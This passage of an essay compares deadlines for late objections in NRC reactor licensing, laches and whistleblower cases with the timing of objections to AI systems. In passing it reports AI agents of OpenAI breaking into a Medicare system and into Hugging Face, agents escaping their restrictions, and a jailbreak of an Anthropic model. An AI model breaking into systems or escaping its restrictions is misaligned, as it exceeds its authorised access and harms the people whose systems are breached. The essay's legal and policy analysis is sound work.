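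After the filing deadline, an objector needs "good cause", which means that the contention rests on new and materially different information and that the objector filed soon after the information appeared. Boards usually allow 30 days, about as long as most German courts allow for urgent applications.

Suppose the NRC announces on 1 February 2026 that a company wants to renew the licence of an ageing reactor. Local residents have until 2 April to object. On 10 June the company publishes an inspection report showing that a cooling pipe is thinner than it had claimed. The residents can still object to the pipe's condition until about 10 July. But if an appendix to the original application gave the same measurements, the June report contains nothing new, and the deadline for objecting to the pipe was 2 April, even if none of the residents had read the appendix.

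The NRC measures delay from when the information became available, even if the objector hadn't noticed it. In a 2004 decision about a uranium enrichment plant, the Commission said that petitioners must examine the public material and set out their claims at the start. That is a lot to ask of residents who have jobs and no engineer to advise them, but it stops people from holding an objection back until it causes the most trouble.

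The NRC can be more forgiving when the cause of the delay is outside the objector's control. A licensing board extended the time to request hearings on the McGuire and Catawba plants because security information was unavailable shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Boards once had more discretion over late contentions. The NRC rule in force in 2008 required them to balance several factors, starting with good cause, so an objector with a weak excuse might still have succeeded on the others. Good cause is now the only test. A summary of an earlier NRC decision states that a board cannot choose among sanctions of varying severity when a contention fails the late-filing test. Unlike an English judge faced with undue delay, the board must reject the contention.

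### The exception for grave issues

Once the board has heard the evidence, it closes the record, and anyone with more evidence must ask the board to reopen it. eCFR's *Motions to reopen*, the rule as it stood in July 2026, requires a motion to be timely and to address a significant safety or environmental issue. The motion must also show that the result would probably have been materially different if the board had considered the new evidence from the beginning.

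The exception applies to the timeliness requirement. The presiding officer, normally the licensing board, has discretion to consider "an exceptionally grave issue" even if the objector raises it late. The rule does not define "exceptionally grave".

Suppose the board closes the record in November, and in January an engineer at the plant tells the residents that managers altered the pipe readings. The residents worry about her job and wait until May to file. Their motion is late, but the board has discretion to excuse the delay if the pipe could burst and leave the reactor without cooling. Even if it did, the residents would still have to show that the true readings would probably have changed the licensing decision.

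The residents would also need evidence in proper form. According to CustomsMobile's *Motions to reopen*, a copy of the rule from May 2025, the motion must come with affidavits that state its factual or technical basis. If it relies on a confidential informant, the residents must identify her to the presiding officer and ask for an order protecting her identity. This is harder on the engineer than the SEC's anonymous reporting, but a board can hardly reopen a reactor case based on claims from someone it cannot question.

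If the motion raises an issue that nobody has argued before, it must also pass the good cause test for late contentions, which requires prompt filing. Read literally, this requirement removes much of the exception's benefit, because the gravest late objection is likely to be one that nobody has raised. A board could avoid the problem by accepting gravity as an excuse for lateness under both tests, but an objector could not count on that.

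### A record that closes by the calendar

The conditions for reopening the record will soon apply in more cases. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a final rule, published on 3 November 2026, for hearings that the NRC announces on or after 3 December. Each hearing will have a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", after which a contention that raises a new issue must meet those conditions.

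In its March proposal, the NRC used a different name for the date and calculated it as if a contention had been filed by the first deadline and heard immediately. The date can therefore pass before any hearing has taken place, and an objector would then have to "reopen" a record that contains no hearing evidence.

The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports hearing limits of 18, 12 or six months, depending on complexity. According to National Law Review, the 18- and 12-month figures are schedules for the NRC's review of the application, and the agency expects hearings to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months, or under six for the simplest cases. On either account, someone who discovers a fault 18 months after the notice will usually face the stricter test.

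The new rule should also help objectors by starting hearings earlier. Hearings used to start only after NRC staff had finished their technical review, but will now start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The March proposal left time for two complete rounds, one for the original contentions and another for issues that emerged later. The NRC acknowledged that people often file new contentions for good reason, such as when the applicant has changed its application.

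### A plant that ran while two motions waited

A pending motion to reopen the record does not necessarily stop a nuclear power plant from running. In *Oystershell Alliance v. NRC* (1986), as reported by ELR, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the NRC violated neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the Administrative Procedure Act when it authorised a plant to run at full power while two such motions were pending.

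The ruling meant that a plant could run while objectors who wanted to stop it waited for the NRC to decide their motion. Whether the NRC had to resolve the motions first is a separate question from whether the objections were sound.

An objector who wants the licence suspended while the NRC considers the objection must ask for a stay. Under the March proposal, which takes its test from a 2019 decision about the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, the objector must show either irreparable harm that is "imminent, certain, and great" or a case so strong that winning is a virtual certainty. Someone with good evidence of a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident would fail the first test, because the harm is not certain, and would have to be almost sure of winning. That seems too strict for hazards that are unlikely but catastrophic.

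The proposal also dealt with filings that delay a licence merely because they are pending. For some facilities, the Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to issue an operating licence without a hearing if nobody has requested one, so a request that arrives in the final week could delay the decision. Under the proposal, a late request would not count as pending until the board had found good cause for it.

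### Petitions with no deadline

People who miss every deadline in the hearing can still petition the NRC. Under eCFR's *Requests for action under this subpart*, "any person" may ask the NRC to start a proceeding to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The rule sets no deadline, so the residents could file a petition the day after the board refused to reopen the record, or ten years later. They would not need to show that the plant affected their own interests.

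A petition can lead to a halt. eCFR's *Orders* lets the Commission begin a proceeding to suspend or revoke a licence by serving an order on the company that holds it. NRC's *Desktop Guide* (2021), written for the staff who review petitions, says the NRC may grant a request in whole or in part. For example, it could order an inspection of the pipe and leave the reactor running.

A petition is much easier to file than a late contention, but it gives the objector less power to force a decision on the evidence. In a hearing, people with an admitted contention can put evidence before an independent board, which must rule on it. A petitioner asks the NRC to act against a plant that the NRC itself licensed, and the agency says it can take enforcement action "if warranted".

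This second route makes the strict hearing deadlines easier to defend, because the NRC can refuse to delay a licence over a late contention and still hear about the danger. But that defence works only if staff examine petitions on their merits and are willing to reverse an earlier approval.

### How much finality a plant needs

Defenders of the deadlines argue that a company cannot finance, build or run a reactor if opponents can restart the argument whenever they like. The law firm Orrick complains in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that NRC hearings have sometimes led to protracted litigation over issues with little effect on health, safety or the environment. Orrick offers this description of the old procedures as a reason to change them.

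In 2015 the NRC was writing procedures for hearings on whether a newly built plant meets the criteria in its licence. Svinicki (2015), in *Commissioner Svinicki's Comments on SECY-15-0010*, rejected the staff's approach and asked for the standards for reopening a hearing record to apply "in all circumstances after the record has closed", without exceptions for particular kinds of hearing. That would be consistent, but people may first see how a plant was actually built just before start-up, so a hearing at that stage is an odd place to insist on finality.

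The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said that the new rule "preserves public participation", according to The Vanguard USA. Some evidence supports him. After public comments, the agency dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing groups, which would have hurt small local organisations most. It also dropped a requirement to argue the merits of a contention before the board had admitted it.

The direct savings are modest. In March the NRC estimated that its changes would save the public, the industry and the government a combined $51.7 million over five years. Applicants benefit more from a predictable decision date. A presidential order of May 2025 directs the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and the agency's older hearing timetable would usually have exceeded that limit.

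A sceptic could reply that the exception for grave issues helps late objectors less than it appears to. The objector has to persuade a board to use its discretion, prove that the outcome would probably have been different and, if the issue is new, explain the delay under a test that makes no exception for gravity. There seems to be no public count of how often the exception has saved a late motion, so it is hard to say whether boards use it sparingly because grave late issues are rare or because the conditions are too demanding. The NRC expects critical issues to arise late only "in rare instances".

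The sceptic has the stronger argument here. Finality is a good reason not to let a late filing hold up a licence automatically, but a much weaker reason not to read the filing. If a late request no longer delays the licence, a more generous exception would do little harm to the applicant until a board found that the danger was real.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reactors and deployed AI systems continue to create risk while they operate, so a late objection can still prevent harm. Stopping either also burdens people who had no part in the delay. A reactor's customers need electricity from another source, and some of Anthropic's customers lost a tool they were using when the US government suspended Fable 5.

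The biggest difference is that an American AI developer does not need a licence to release a model, so no public notice starts a 60-day period and no independent board has to answer an objection.

The NRC can judge whether information is new because the application and earlier evidence show what people could have known before. Outsiders had no such record in the Fable dispute. A deadline based on new information would be hard to apply to most AI systems until developers published enough about them to show what could have been known earlier.

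AI systems also change faster than reactors, though reactors change more than they appear to. Companies request so many reactor licence amendments that the NRC generally publishes notices of the proposed changes every month. Each notice gives people a chance to request a hearing, although they challenge only a small number of the changes. An AI developer can change a model just as often without giving the public that chance. If an objector spends two months documenting a fault, the company may already have replaced the version she tested.

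When the NRC certifies a standard reactor design, it settles the design questions for later plants that use it, and objectors normally cannot raise them again without a waiver. A family living beside a proposed plant may therefore find that the time to question its design ended before anyone had chosen the site. AI regulators could face the same problem if they ever approved models in advance, because many companies build products on the same model. If approval settled the model's safety for all of them, a hospital that bought a medicines assistant five years later could be too late to object to a fault it had no earlier reason to look for.

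## Reasons for and against counting delay, compared across the cases

The table compares the seven cases. Where nobody has ruled on the delay, the trigger is the event from which it seems most natural to count.

| Who spoke | Trigger | Length of delay | Explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMI, against Meta | Meta's announcement | 74 days | None the court accepted | Bar on the urgent request |
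| Musk, against OpenAI | When he had reason to discover the change | At least three years | OpenAI's leaders had misled him | Bar on his claims |
| US Commerce Department, against Anthropic | Hearing of Amazon's jailbreak | One day; unknown for its broader objections | None given | None |
| OpenAI, about its own agent | Finding the Medicare break-in | At least 29 days | Checking the facts | Public rebuke, which is close to a penalty on the speaker |
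| Whistleblowers, to the SEC | Knowing of the fraud, or first believing in it | Months to over five years | Fear for a career, anonymity, doubts about the SEC | Penalty on the speaker (a smaller award) |
| Jacob Coxon, about OpenAI and Anthropic | No agreed date | Up to three years | Apparently needed to see a second company from inside | None from his employer |
| Late objectors to nuclear licences | Public notice, or new information | Over 60 days, or over about 30 after new information | Must amount to "good cause" | Bar in the hearing, with an exception for grave issues |

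Each of the three bars closed only one procedure, leaving another way to raise a continuing danger. SOMI could still bring a full action against Meta, a reactor's neighbours can still petition the NRC, and state attorneys general can act against OpenAI regardless of what Musk knew in 2021. But these routes are worse. A full action would end long after Meta had trained its models on the posts, a petitioner cannot force the NRC to rule on the evidence, and California's attorney general had already approved the conversion that Musk wanted to undo.

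No decision in the table openly gives an objection less weight because it came late. The German judges thought a breach was very likely, and Services Australia tested OpenAI's claim and found it true. In ordinary arguments, though, giving a late objection less weight is probably the most common response.

### Waiting as evidence that nothing was urgent

American judges sometimes treat a long delay as a sign that a matter is not urgent. In *The Arc of California v. Douglas* (2014), a federal appeals court considered California's cuts in payments for services to people with developmental disabilities. The trial judge had counted a delay of more than two years against the groups that sued. The appeals court found that the record did not support this figure, because one of the measures still in dispute was only months old and the harm came from several cuts together.

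The court then advised the trial judge that a failure to seek help can suggest that the need isn't urgent, but that courts are "loath to withhold relief solely on that ground". It added that delay is weak evidence when an injury is continuing and getting worse, and that someone who waits until she can make a credible case that the harm is irreparable may be "prudent rather than dilatory".

Delay is the best evidence that a harm is tolerable when the objector is the person suffering it. If a man puts up with a noisy machine next door for two years, he probably does not find it unbearable. But SOMI, a foundation in the Netherlands, was suing for German consumers, most of whom had not chosen to wait. Its delay was evidence about how the foundation makes decisions, but hardly any evidence of how much the training mattered to a woman whose photograph was in the data.

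Urgency is a legal condition of an interim order, so a court can reasonably refuse one to an objector who cannot explain why they waited. This argument does not justify refusing a full examination or ordering a weaker remedy afterwards.

### Tactical delay

Lawsuits over a ski resort in Arizona provide an unusually clear example of bad faith. In 2005 the US Forest Service approved a plan by Arizona Snowbowl to make snow from treated wastewater. Native American tribes and environmental groups sued and lost, and in June 2009 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. About three months later, a new group of plaintiffs filed a similar suit through the same lawyer. The new plaintiffs had followed the first case closely enough to call it "our prior court case" on their website, and some had raised money for it.

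In *Save the Peaks Coalition v. USFS* (2012), the Ninth Circuit called the suit a "gross abuse of the judicial process" and found that the group had held its claims back on purpose, but it refused to apply laches. It examined the claims about the risk of swallowing the snow and rejected them because the Forest Service had studied that risk properly.

SOMI also waited until its lawyers had lost a similar case for another association, but there was much less evidence that its delay was tactical. The Arizona group got a ruling on the merits even though its delay was proven to be tactical, while SOMI got only some remarks in passing. Much of this difference is because SOMI was asking for an urgent order and the Arizona group was bringing a full case.

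Bad faith is a good reason to make an objector pay costs, but it justifies disbelieving her only on points that depend on her word. The snowmaking claims depended on a published environmental study, which meant the same thing whoever had filed the suit. Musk's account of when he understood OpenAI's plans did depend on his word, so it was fair to consider his motives there. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that the evidence included texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg about possibly buying OpenAI together. The texts might make a juror doubt his explanation for waiting, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise.

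Some delays that look tactical are attempts to settle the matter without suing. In a 1997 appeal on FindLaw, a group opposing a telescope project said it had lobbied the Forest Service instead of joining an earlier lawsuit. The trial judge had treated its absence from that lawsuit as a lack of diligence. But Ninth Circuit judges assessing diligence in environmental cases also consider whether the objector tried to communicate with the agency before suing. Musk's early complaints to his co-founders would have helped him under that approach, but under a limitation period they helped OpenAI because they showed what he knew.

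### Old evidence and a running system

The studio in the *Raging Bull* case complained that it had lost evidence while Paula Petrella waited to sue. The US Supreme Court replied that a copyright owner has to prove her case, so missing evidence is as likely to hurt her case as the studio's. The Copyright Office also kept the original work on file, which reduced the need for witnesses.

Fading evidence is therefore a reason to discount a delayed objection, but only on points where the evidence has faded, such as what Altman told Musk in 2020. The engineer in the medicines assistant case had better evidence in month nine than in month one, because by then she could reproduce the mistake at will.

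Her complaint is harder to check once the company has replaced the version she tested. The company can largely prevent this problem by keeping old versions and their logs. If it deletes them after receiving her complaint, it should not be able to argue that her delay prevented it from checking.

### What the other side has to lose

The legal doctrine of laches gives the most developed answer to when delay should matter. Delay counts under laches only if it harmed the other side, which lawyers call "prejudice". Bray (2014), in *A Little Bit of Laches Goes a Long Way*, explains that the claimant's reason for waiting also matters.

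Before the Supreme Court heard Petrella's case, Bray argued that laches should restrict court orders such as injunctions but not claims for damages, because injunctions are more vulnerable to the passage of time. A judge can adjust a sum of money for inflation, but an order to undo something may become impossible to carry out. A claimant can also wait to see whether an asset becomes valuable before asking for it. Injunctions also generally cost more to obey and supervise.

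Shutting down the AI assistant would disrupt hospitals far more in year three than in year one, because they would have built their routines around it, whereas compensating a patient for a wrong dose would take much the same in either year. So the law of laches suggests treating delay mainly as a reason to limit the remedy. The US Supreme Court was even more lenient towards late claimants than Bray had proposed. It held that if a claim is brought within the period set by Congress, delay can rule out a court order at the start of the case only in extraordinary circumstances.

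The snowmaking case shows how hard it can be to prove prejudice. Construction had not begun when the second group sued, so the harm it feared was still avoidable. The Ninth Circuit ignored what the resort had spent after the suit began. It also ignored the resort's financial losses, which the court's earlier decisions treat as irrelevant in environmental cases. It contrasted the case with an earlier one in which laches did apply, where builders had finished 35% of a telescope project before the objectors sued.

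The court explained that judges are very reluctant to let a plaintiff's delay defeat an environmental claim because the damage does not fall only on her. The same reason fits AI safety closely, since the users of a dangerous assistant, like the people who would have swallowed the snow, could be harmed whether or not they raised the objection.

By contrast, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court did not consider whether SOMI's delay had harmed Meta. German law did not require it to, since the issue was urgency. But Meta would have struggled to show harm. From 12 May it was defending a lawsuit in Cologne over the same training, so SOMI's silence can hardly have led it to think nobody objected.

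Reliance on a system is also different from reliance on an objector's silence. Suppose the company behind the medicines assistant spends $6 million on it before the engineer has firm knowledge of the fault in month seven, $3 million over the next two months, before she reports it, and $1 million afterwards. Her silence can have cost the company at most $3 million, and only if it would have stopped spending had she spoken. In the *Raging Bull* case, the US Supreme Court similarly told the trial judge to examine the studio's claimed reliance closely, including how early the studio knew of Petrella's complaint and whether it could itself have asked a court to settle the question.

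People can come to rely on an AI system while a case is in court, even when the objector sued promptly. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, notes that The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and that the case had passed 1,300 docket entries but was not close to a trial court decision. Meanwhile, AI companies attracted enormous investment and businesses built the tools into their work. He argues that judges will now find it very hard to rule that training on freely available text breaches copyright, because so much depends on the answer. If he is right, the newspaper may get a weaker remedy because of a delay it mostly did not cause.

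Customers who depend on a system deserve consideration no matter who caused the delay. Their dependence is a reason to phase in a fix or give notice, but it doesn't justify leaving the objection unread, because no one can design a phased fix without first examining the fault.

### The value of an early warning

The best argument for attaching some consequence to delay is that early warnings prevent more harm than late ones. Suppose the dosage fault injures five patients a month, and the company would fix it on the day of a report but otherwise leave the assistant unchanged for 36 months after release. A report two months after release would prevent 170 injuries, while a report after eight months would prevent 140.

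The delay injures thirty people, which is serious enough to justify rewarding the engineer who speaks first. But refusing the later report would injure another 140, which is a strong reason not to bar late objections. The argument therefore supports penalizing the person who objects late or, preferably, giving a bonus for promptness, which is less likely to frighten late objectors into silence.

### The danger is still there

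The simplest reason against counting delay is that a fault doesn't become safer because someone was slow to mention it. This is a decisive reason not to bar anyone from examining a continuing hazard, but it is no reason to reject a fine, because the company can still fix the fault.

A defender of the system might argue that an assistant that has served millions of people for eight months without an accident is probably safer than the objector fears. This is a fair point about frequent faults but a weak one about rare disasters, because a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each month would get through eight months without one more than 99% of the time. In either case, the evidence is the safety record, which would be the same if the objector had spoken on the first day.

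Knowledge of AI hazards also tends to build up slowly. An engineer sees one odd answer, then three, then a pattern. The judges in *The Arc of California v. Douglas* faced a similar problem, because the size of the harm became apparent only as one payment cut followed another. Their reference to a "credible case" suggests a usable trigger for safety objections, the point when the objector could have written a report that a sensible manager would have acted on. The engineer reaches that point around month seven.

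This trigger can be abused, because a nervous person can always run one more test. It also does little to help someone who has already announced the conclusion. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that Musk said at trial he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. But in 2020 he had publicly accused Microsoft of capturing the company.

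### Concealment and updates

If the time limit for objections runs from a system's release, a developer benefits from hiding a fault until the limit expires. Starting the clock at discovery removes most of that benefit, but a developer can still gain by announcing enough to start the clock while withholding the details an objector would need to prove anything. SOMI was still complaining of missing detail in August 2025, four months after the announcement that started its clock.

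A developer that wants delay counted from an early announcement should have to show that the announcement covered the practice in dispute. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court compared Meta's April notices with the disputed practice. This requirement protects against false announcements, but less well against vague ones.

Updates to a deployed system can help the objector, because an update that does new harm could restart the count of delay. The US Supreme Court distinguishes a new wrong, which starts its own time limit, from the lingering effects of an old one. A new wrong must do harm beyond what earlier acts had already caused. The court's example was an employer that missed a series of scheduled pension payments. The limit was six years, and the pension fund's trustees sued just over six years after the first missed payment, so they were too late for that payment but in time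 for the rest.

Under the same rule, each new batch of posts that Meta feeds into training would be a new harm. The continued presence of a post in an old model would be a lingering effect, and the time for complaining about it would run out. An update that only changes the colour of a button would not restart the time limit.

Developers could object that a time limit that keeps restarting leaves them open to claims indefinitely, but the rule also limits what a late claimant can win, because she recovers nothing for wrongs outside the period. OpenAI similarly argued that Musk could not claim for harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Such a limit protects a developer's past earnings without permitting it to continue the conduct that caused the harm.

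### How much less to believe a late objection

Invented numbers make the case for discounting delayed objections easier to judge. Suppose 30% of safety objections are sound, and long delay occurs in 40% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones, perhaps because people who report a real fault are keener to get it fixed.

| Out of 100 objections | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
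| Late | 12 | 42 | 22% |
| Prompt | 18 | 28 | 39% |
| All | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Learning that an objection is late lowers the chance that it is sound from 30% to about 22%. That drop matters, but twelve of the thirty sound objections are late, so a company that barred late ones would miss 40% of the real faults that people reported to it.

An explanation for the delay can bring the chance that an objection is sound back to 30%. Suppose a former employee had signed a contract that forbade her to speak for two years. The contract would have delayed her whether or not her objection was sound, so the delay no longer helps to distinguish sound objections from unsound ones. If such contracts delay half of each kind, 15 sound and 35 unsound objections are delayed, so 30% of the delayed objections are sound.

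Some explanations for the delay should raise the figure above 30%. Suppose nine of the twelve late objectors who were right had spent the time testing the fault, and so had fourteen of the forty-two who were wrong. Then 9 of the 23 late objectors who had run tests would be right, or 39%. But the explanation has to be checkable, so the manager should ask for the test results, since anyone can claim to have been testing.

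Nobody seems to have measured how often prompt and late safety objections prove correct, so the 40% and 60% figures could be too high or too low. Late objections could be more reliable if fear delays people with serious evidence more than people with vague complaints. The cases here cannot settle the question, since OpenAI's late notice was accurate but the late snowmaking claims were not. The SEC's late tips look excellent only because the agency doesn't pay for tips that fail. It has the failed tips too, so it could compare how often early and late tips succeeded.

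Even if the invented figures were right, they would rarely change the decision to investigate. Suppose a review costs $20,000 and would prevent all the remaining harm if the objection is sound. If the objection has a 30% chance of being sound, the review pays for itself when that harm exceeds about $67,000. At 22%, the threshold is about $90,000. If the review also has only an even chance of finding a real fault, and half of the harm has already happened, the threshold at 22% rises to about $360,000 in total harm, which one serious injury could easily exceed.

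Discounting an objection for delay matters more when someone asks for a halt before any review. If switching the system off for a week costs its users $10 million and there is a 30% chance that the fault is real, the halt is worthwhile only if a real fault would cause more than about $33 million in harm that the halt would prevent. If the discount lowers that chance to 22%, the threshold rises to about $45 million. A quick review is much cheaper than a halt, so it makes sense to review most doubtful late objections at once and decide on the halt afterwards.

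A company with more objections than it can review might use lateness to decide which to review first. If it could review only 46 of the 100, choosing the prompt ones would find 18 real faults, while choosing at random would find about 14. Sorting by the severity of the alleged harm would usually be better, because a late report of a possible death should come before a prompt report of a spelling mistake.

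### When developers choose their moment

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed with him. All four had spent years building the systems whose development they now wanted to slow, so their objection came late.

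President Trump dismissed the calls two days later. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The calls were indeed odd, since the executives either were asking for a rule that would ruin them or expected to survive it.

The second possibility is more likely, though the danger could still be real. A slowdown that binds everyone would spare the leading companies an expensive race and might keep smaller rivals from catching up. The call also carried little short-term risk, because the House of Representatives had only one more week to act before a break until after the midterm elections. But there is also an ordinary explanation for speaking in September: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Coxon had resigned four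 days before the call.

The executives' interests give more reason to doubt the remedy they propose than the hazard they describe. Officials don't have to trust Amodei to test whether agents break out of their restrictions. They should be much more suspicious of the details of a slowdown, such as which companies it covers and whether it freezes the companies' current ranking. Four competitors agreed on the warning, and two of them had just fought each other in court. That makes it unlikely that the warning was one company's trick, though all four could still share an interest in it.

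Developers can also exploit other people's delay. A company that receives a private warning in March might rush its product to market in April, then argue in June that too many customers depend on it to allow a halt. The Ninth Circuit removed part of this incentive by ignoring everything a defendant spends after the lawsuit starts. For safety objections, the better cut-off would be the day the developer first received the warning, because after that it was investing at its own risk.

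### The three speakers

Most of the reasons for counting delay apply fully to a developer reporting on its own system. It holds the evidence, it can act without anyone's permission, and more people come to rely on the product each day the developer stays silent. But giving a late report less weight would make little sense, because companies seldom gain by inventing faults in their own models, and OpenAI's notice to Services Australia was more believable because it was embarrassing. A company that reports late should instead face a penalty, set well below the one for saying nothing. When a developer objects to a competitor's system, however, its timing deserves the scepticism that Musk's received.

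A regulator's delay should mostly affect the remedy. Users may have adopted a system partly because officials left it alone, and they need time to adjust. The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. A developer would surely argue that a risk officials had known about for six months could not be imminent. The strength of that argument should depend on what changed in those six months. If a new test turned a vague worry into a specific one, the delay does not show that the risk was remote. If officials had the same information throughout, the developer can fairly question their diligence, though a judge would still have to decide whether the catastrophe was imminent.

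The bill would also provide for audits of developers, which would help establish what officials knew and when. Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them. That would make a late halt quicker, but it would not compensate the people who lose the service.

The case for counting delay is weakest when the objection comes from an insider. Customers cannot have relied on an engineer's silence, because they did not know she existed. The company seldom relied on it either, since it had its own logs and testers. The remaining reason to count her delay is that she would have spoken sooner if she had believed what she now says, but fear of losing her job explains her silence at least as well. Before counting the delay against her, a manager should ask why she waited. Even then, it should lower the manager's confidence only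 in the parts of her account that nobody can check.
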